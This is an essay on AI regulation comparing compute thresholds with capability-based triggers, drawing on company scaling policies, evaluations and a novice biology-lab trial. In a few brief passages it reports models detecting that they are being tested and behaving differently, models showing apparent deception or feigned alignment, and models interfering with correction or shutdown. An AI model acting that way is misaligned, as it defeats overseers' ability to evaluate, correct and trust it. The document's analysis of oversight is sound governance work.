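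After training, an auditor can check a model's total compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their rated speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates GPT-4's total at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. This check would expose a developer who reported a tenth of the true figure, but probably not one who left out 20 percent.

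Regulators cannot yet measure compute independently. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use.

Outsiders have more trouble determining a model's training computation, because many developers keep it secret. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the EU's threshold.

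Still, the method works only because models with more training computation tend to score better. That correlation was the main reason to think computation could serve as a proxy for danger.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
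| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |

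Under the EU's Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The developer can argue that its model does not present systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold, although Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

President Biden issued the US order in October 2023. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Clark, 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, came out the following month.

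California's law sets two levels of duties, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties, including explaining publicly how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

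Developers in California have to count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" towards the 10²⁶ total, as well as the first training run (Davis Polk, 2025).

### What a fixed number assumes

A legislator who writes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a law assumes that compute will remain a good indicator of capability, that better algorithms will not let developers build equally dangerous models with far less compute, and that a manageable number of models will exceed the threshold.

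Algorithms are the easiest of these to work through. If an ability takes *C* FLOP today and training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C / gᵗ*.

If training a model with a given ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency triples every year, it would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. California's threshold would stop covering new models with that ability almost immediately, and the EU's would stop in the third year.

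Tripling is a reasonable central assumption, but the true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over two years, the 10²⁶ in the example could therefore fall to between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵.

A legislator can prepare for this by setting the threshold low. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute the dangerous ability requires today would last 2.1 years, and one set at a hundredth would last 4.2. If efficiency improved fivefold each year, the first would last only 1.4 years. A lower threshold lasts longer but also covers more harmless models.

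The growth of training runs has the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest training run in two years would use 25 times as much computation as the largest today, and many ordinary models would exceed a threshold set at today's maximum.

A fixed threshold can therefore become both too high to catch a particular danger and too low to single out the leading models, so people looking at the same trends can reasonably ask for changes in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, while Anthropic now wants American legislators to lower theirs to 10²⁵.

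Models also gain some capability outside the training run whose computation developers count. A model may do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation during inference, when it produces its answer. Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the computation that produced them. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold and the revoked US one both ignore inference. He still considers such thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but inadequate by themselves.

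### How many models cross

In 2025, many people expected a fixed threshold to cover too many models. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and heavy investment would cause "scope creep" by pushing more developers over the threshold.

The same year, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶, both with 90 percent confidence. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would instead cover about 14 to 16 models a year.

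A second, nearer-term forecast comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection extrapolates trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released each year. The 2027 figure would fall to about 10 if investment levelled off and only one or two developers kept up, and rise to about 80 if investment boomed and spread to more developers.

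These forecasts are hard to check. Epoch AI's detailed list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, the latest from mid-2025, and the institute could not rule out another 22. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the listed models crossed the threshold at a rate of about 15 a year. To reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, another 70 would have to cross in the following three and a half years, or 20 a year, which is only a modest increase.

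The forecasts for 10²⁶ look less secure. On the same list, only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, has a reasonably firm estimate above that level. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, and several other models have no numerical estimate. For the total to reach 30 by January 2027, a great many models would have had to cross the threshold in 18 months. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so this may have happened, but no public count exists to confirm it.

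As a developer becomes more efficient, estimates based on test scores will also tend to overstate its training computation by more. A better training method raises a model's score for the same computation, so an outsider who assumes the old efficiency will conclude that the developer used more computation than it did. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training computation of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores.

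### The argument in 2024

The academic debate began before there was much evidence of this kind. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation was "currently" the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. They wanted their initial filter to use a metric that was easy to measure and available early.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued the same year that governments' existing compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators who set a fixed number overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

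One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The parameter counts somewhat overstate the problem for compute thresholds, because Meta trained the smaller model on about four times as much text. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's computation. A fivefold gain in roughly a year is still large, and it would soon undermine a threshold that had no margin.

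A loose relationship could still be good enough for Heim and Koessler's filter. Their real disagreement with Hooker was over how quickly the relationship would weaken and whether a rough filter would be worth having in the meantime.

By early 2025 the sceptics had a stronger case. Developers had started to get substantial gains from letting models reason for longer and from training them further after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities, and that recent events had undermined that belief.

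### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees safety as the company scales up its models, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some used considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

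McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He also said that because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

This is strong evidence for Hooker's side of the argument, though it comes from one company. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the computation xAI had used the year before. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is an ordinary rate of progress, it rises fivefold in about a year and a half, roughly the time between Grok 4 and McCandlish's statement. That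 would have been enough to match Grok 4 with a training run below California's threshold, but not to go well beyond it.

McCandlish's account also fits what METR found when it examined Anthropic between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation for the company's faster progress.

Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, and outsiders cannot check the figures. However, McCandlish said the lower threshold Anthropic wants would probably affect it more than most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models brought under the rules. He also accepted that publishing the information would help rivals. Neither admission proves him right, but the disclosure would be an unlikely way to gain an advantage over smaller companies.

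Computation still appears to matter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $100 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure.

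AI companies also use their compute to serve customers, run experiments and do other work that the count for a single model leaves out. Transformer describes how these uses competed with training at OpenAI when the company had roughly 500,000 chips. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run could have occupied around half the company's chips for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible" when OpenAI needed them for users and research.

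The total computation a company uses may therefore still be a reasonable guide to how capable its models will be, even if the size of a single training run is a poor one.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025, it described 10²⁶ as a starting point. In June 2026, about nine months after the governor signed the law, it began recommending 10²⁵ for models from large developers. The lower number also appeared in draft federal legislation that Anthropic shared with some congressional offices.

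David Sacks objected to the draft in October under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", as 24/7 Wall St. reported. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. At the end of November, he argued that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP behind leading models, and that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

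His figure for the frontier is hard to reconcile with the public evidence. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is about half of 10²⁷, so the gap would be a factor of 50. A developer may have secretly trained a larger model. But if McCandlish is right, several leading models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks assumes that a model with a hundredth of the computation must be far less capable, but the relationship between computation and capability has weakened.

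His claim about who will cross 10²⁵ in future is better supported. Epoch AI's list includes two models from start-ups at about that level, Inflection-2 from 2023 and Mistral Large from 2024. At the rough price above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost around $10 million in early 2025. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year. If training costs fell at the same rate, the run would cost about $2 million by early 2029, which many companies could afford.

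Whether that would harm them depends on the rest of the law. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law with a similar condition would spare most start-ups however cheap training became. A law that imposed the same audits on every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP would harm start-ups, as Sacks fears. His objection therefore supports exempting small companies more than it supports raising the threshold, which would also exempt large companies that train efficiently.

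An exemption based on revenue also has a drawback, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to whether its model could help somebody make a weapon.

The same draft bill has provoked a separate argument about "risk thresholds", which concern how much harm counts as catastrophic and are easy to confuse with compute thresholds. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had copied the risk thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

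### Which forecast failed

Premise 2 of the argument for capability triggers is that a fixed threshold works only if experts' forecasts are right. The events of 2026 support a narrower version of this premise.

Algorithmic progress was foreseeable. Estimates of its speed were public well before California passed SB 53, and legislators could have extrapolated from them that models of a given ability would soon need much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But a threshold can still catch the leading models if developers use the compute they save for larger training runs, and in 2025 there was good reason to expect that they would. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ FLOP but that "future models will be much bigger", according to a note published by Willison (2025). If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Epoch AI's estimate for that model, its successors would have reached about 1.7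 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, above California's threshold.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the compute threshold. The forecast that failed concerned how leading developers would use their chips, and people who extrapolated the trend in training computation would have made the same mistake. This is evidence against concluding from the forecasting record that extrapolation is always the safe choice. The choice of trend matters, because the two trends here pointed in different directions.

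California's rule failed only in part. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish spoke of "most" Claude models, which suggests that at least one crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer and must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the state requires reports on new models and incidents only when they involve frontier models, which excludes any Claude model below the threshold. The law can therefore cover the company while missing some of its most capable products. It would not cover a competitor that reached the same capabilities without crossing 10²⁶ FLOP.

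Under the law, the California Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

On the present evidence, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ has held up better than one of 10²⁶. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to bring more Claude models under regulation, so at least some of them must lie between the two thresholds. The EU's Act already covers models in that range, though it also produces the false alarms that Sacks complains of. Its threshold held up better because it left ten times as much room for error, not because it forecast more accurately which models would be dangerous. If the EU had raised it to 10²⁶, as it was advised to, it would have lost that room shortly before it was needed.

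## Triggers tied to observed capability

A capability trigger would have treated Anthropic's efficient models and xAI's much larger ones alike, because it depends on what a model can do. It would not have needed a forecast of how leading developers would use their chips, which is the forecast that failed in 2026. Premise 3 is the broader claim that capability triggers need no long-range forecasts of this kind. AI companies have used such triggers since 2023, so we now have some experience for judging that claim.

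The idea took its present form that year, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on what they called responsible scaling policies. His Carnegie Endowment primer calls the idea "if-then commitments", a name he credits to another paper. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists three original aims: to make companies build safeguards with some urgency, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause in AI development was not among them, although many people assumed it was. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and led the latest rewrite of its policy, so he is partly assessing his own work.

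Eleven companies have followed Anthropic in publishing such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies and finds that nine cover how often the company will test its models and eight cover the conditions under which it would halt development. Only seven cover elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do.

### From a harm to a trigger

Drafters start by naming a harm, and two companies that build similar models have chosen different ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or act against their operators' wishes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and automated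 research, but has no threshold for manipulation or nuclear weapons.

The next step is to describe the capability that would make the harm possible. Google DeepMind identifies foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for any one of them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

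The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare experts such a project would need. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

A capability trigger requires someone to choose tests. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes several substitutes. Researchers can give novices comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future model and advise novices over chat, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions that are easier than the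 real task. A model that fails them would probably be a poor adviser on weapons, but one that passes could still be a poor adviser.

Drafters also need to set a passing level, with some margin because companies test only at intervals. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that could reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment. Anthropic's lower biological threshold has no number. The company says AI is changing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has reached it.

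For its lower threshold, Anthropic promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen for dangerous questions and answers. Vetted users can get exemptions, outsiders earn rewards for finding ways around the screening, and security controls make the model harder to steal. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the relevant level before choosing specific safeguards. Under the early "Beta" version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the primer describes, the company could not release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and could not continue developing one that it rated "critical". In 2025 OpenAI kept these two ratings and dropped the two lower ones, which had carried few consequences.

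Finally, someone has to judge the result, and at present the developer does. At Anthropic, internal specialists write a risk report, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. Google DeepMind also makes its own decisions, and may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public.

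### What the companies changed

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding security measures in the second group. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

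Anthropic's new policy worried Williams and Freund at first, but they came to accept most of it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research group GovAI. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular risk reports. Williams and Freund still fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return.

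Competition is a reason for a company not to promise a unilateral pause. It is a much weaker argument against a law, because a law would bind the company's domestic competitors too. Legislators can therefore learn more from the change about voluntary promises than about capability triggers.

Anthropic's later changes are more relevant to triggers because they concern how the thresholds are defined. In May 2026, the company rewrote its higher biological threshold to match more closely the danger it had in mind. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In the company's example, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary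 year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. The threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing down.

Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to apply. For example, the range of METR's October estimate of the company's speed-up was too wide to settle whether progress had doubled. The estimate was also based on well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to overall capability.

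Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced the threshold for manipulation and new procedures for models that might interfere with attempts to correct or shut them down. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update.

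### The forecasts a trigger still needs

Choosing which capabilities to watch also requires forecasting, and some early choices have already proved wrong. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had specified did not justify those safeguards. Under the revised policy, reaching that level would lead to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them.

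*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, draws the opposite lesson from this kind of history. Somebody writing triggers in 2020 might well have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. But that person might also have picked the wrong warning signs, as Anthropic thinks it did in 2023. A trigger offers little protection if developers can drop it whenever they reach it, but if they can't, they may have to act on an old guess that nobody believes any more.

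Capability tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want governments to be able to halt large training runs, would use computation as the main trigger in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Broad capability tests would only help to adjust the threshold, which regulators could lower whenever a model matched the best existing performance with less computation.

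That adjustment would have helped with efficient models like Anthropic's. For unknown dangers, though, a compute threshold has an advantage only if the duty attached to it works without anyone knowing what the danger is. Stopping the training run or protecting the model from theft would work, but testing the model would not, because the testers wouldn't know what to look for either. The Carnegie Endowment primer defends triggers on the related ground that many different dangers call for the same safeguards. A developer who secures a model because of the risk of biological weapons also protects it against misuse that nobody has foreseen.

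The developer must also forecast how much warning it will get. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The buffer would last about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the company's own example. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it lacked methods to predict one with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead, and its revised policy calls for informal estimates of how further progress will affect a model's abilities. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes its own buffer too small.

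Some safeguards would take longer to build than any plausible buffer allows. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People at the company generally understood its old policy to require protection against theft by governments at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide this protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. To have such protection in place on time, a government would have to start work long before any test gave a warning.

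The third forecast is how much the model will improve after release, as other people give it new tools, train it further and find better ways to prompt it. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing with the kinds of software and extra computation that others are likely to add. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new assessments after six months of such improvements, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

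This matters less when the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can add safeguards later. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Before publishing, the developer has to consider everything people might do with the model for as long as it remains useful.

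Premise 3 is therefore roughly right when the developer keeps control of the model and can install the safeguards within months, because the trigger then depends only on short-range forecasts, where skilled forecasters have a fairly good record. The premise is wrong when the weights are published or the safeguards take years to build, because the trigger then depends on forecasts about as long-range as those behind a compute threshold.

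### Errors in testing

A test can understate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard enough. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. It thought the resulting error was probably small. Testers have to try as hard as somebody who wants to misuse the model, so they also have to judge how much effort an attacker would make. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

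Easy tests also lose their value once nearly every model passes them. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous and knows that any dangerous model would pass a certain test. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71 percent*.

Once 90 percent of harmless models also pass, the probability that a passing model is dangerous falls to 22 percent, and the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass. A failed test would still suggest that a model is harmless, but capable models no longer fail.

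Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the results don't show that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

In such a zone, much depends on who decides. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

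Anthropic's solution was to reduce the consequences of reporting high risk, on the theory that people will describe risks more honestly if doing so doesn't oblige them to stop. This may well improve the reports, but a report of high risk then need not change what the company does. Appointing an outside judge would address the conflict of interest without weakening the trigger. Anthropic now requires an outside review when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund accept that few organisations are ready to do such reviews, but think Anthropic could help create more by promising to use them.

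### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model could give a novice significant help with a weapon.

That was enough because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. The first version relied on tests specified in advance. Under the new version, the company had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and a model it could not clear would get stronger safeguards. If the rule had required proof of danger, Opus 4 would not have had the stronger safeguards. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

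Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without the policy, since the work involved many teams with other priorities. The company also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but "We cannot rule it out" proved a weak argument. A law would remove the need to win this argument each time, but its drafters would have to decide in advance whether the developer must prove safety or the regulator must prove danger, a choice that mattered more than any test score in the decision on Opus 4.

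### Novices in the laboratory

The following month, researchers began a trial of several leading models, including Opus 4, in a real laboratory. This was the experiment whose result forecasters had overestimated, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

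The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
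|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row is one person, five against four, and is not statistically significant. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

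Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

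These figures are compatible with the models' very high scores on virology tests. Experts write the questions for such tests in technical language, and an expert can often tell when an answer is bad. A novice may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and the AI group was no better than the other group at requesting the right ones, though it made its first requests sooner. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

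The novices may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But the people who used AI most did no better on the cell-growing task, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Another reason is that a project fails if any essential step fails. Suppose 55 percent of novices can do the first of three steps, 20 percent the second and 60 percent the third, and that success on one step does not affect the others. The share who complete all three is

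*0.55 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 6.6 percent*.

If AI raises the first figure to 69 percent and does not change the others, the total rises only to 8.3 percent. A test of the first step would show a clear benefit, but a 150-person trial of the whole project would almost certainly not detect one.

A trigger based on written tests would therefore have applied to the models of mid-2025, but one requiring a proven benefit in the laboratory would not. The answer is less clear for other definitions. Karnofsky's example of a "substantial" chance was more than 10 percent. The AI group succeeded about half that often, on a project easier than making a weapon, although four successes are too few to rule out a true rate of 10 percent. If the rule instead applied when AI doubled a novice's chances, the trial could not establish whether these models met it, because the estimated range includes both no benefit and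 more than double.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic says that by the time such studies finish, companies have more powerful models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, eight months after their trial began, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. For safeguards that cost little and are easy to remove, such as classifiers, it makes sense to act on the written tests and accept some false alarms. A rule that stopped a company from releasing a model would need better evidence than a high score on a written test. But a legislator who waited for a trial to provide that evidence would be regulating models that companies had already surpassed.

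### Mythos 5.2 and sudden change

By late 2026 Anthropic was treating its models as having reached the lower biological threshold, so attention had moved to the higher one, which covers novel weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the kind of tests behind this judgment would reveal a step change before it happened.

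His doubt is reasonable, because even steady progress can produce a sudden change in results. If a project has ten essential steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the project about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Testers who scored each step would anticipate this jump, which would appear sudden if they looked only at completed projects.

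Scoring the steps works for tasks that experts understand, such as growing cells. It is much harder for a weapon that nobody has designed, because nobody can list all the steps or know which one is holding a team back. The higher threshold concerns this kind of project. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not predict its buffer with confidence, but it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need numerical predictions later. If improvement stops being smooth, the company's main protection is to leave a wider margin below the threshold, which would put more harmless models under the stronger safeguards.

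## The costs of error and delay

Requiring expensive safeguards well before models reach a dangerous capability gives developers more time to prepare, but it also applies those safeguards to more models that are harmless. A legislator can learn from the forecasting record roughly how often each kind of error will happen. To choose a rule, the legislator also has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and to allow for warnings that are correct but come too late.

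### Misses and false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute threshold misses 40 percent of dangerous models and burdens 20 percent of harmless ones. A capability trigger burdens only 10 percent of harmless models and fails to activate for 20 percent of dangerous ones. It activates for the other 80 percent, but in 30 percent of those cases the safeguards come too late. These delays affect another 24 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.3), so the trigger fails on 44 percent in total, compared with 40 percent for the threshold.

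| Out of 1,000 models | Compute threshold | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, never covered | 40 | 20 |
| Dangerous, covered too late | 0 | 24 |
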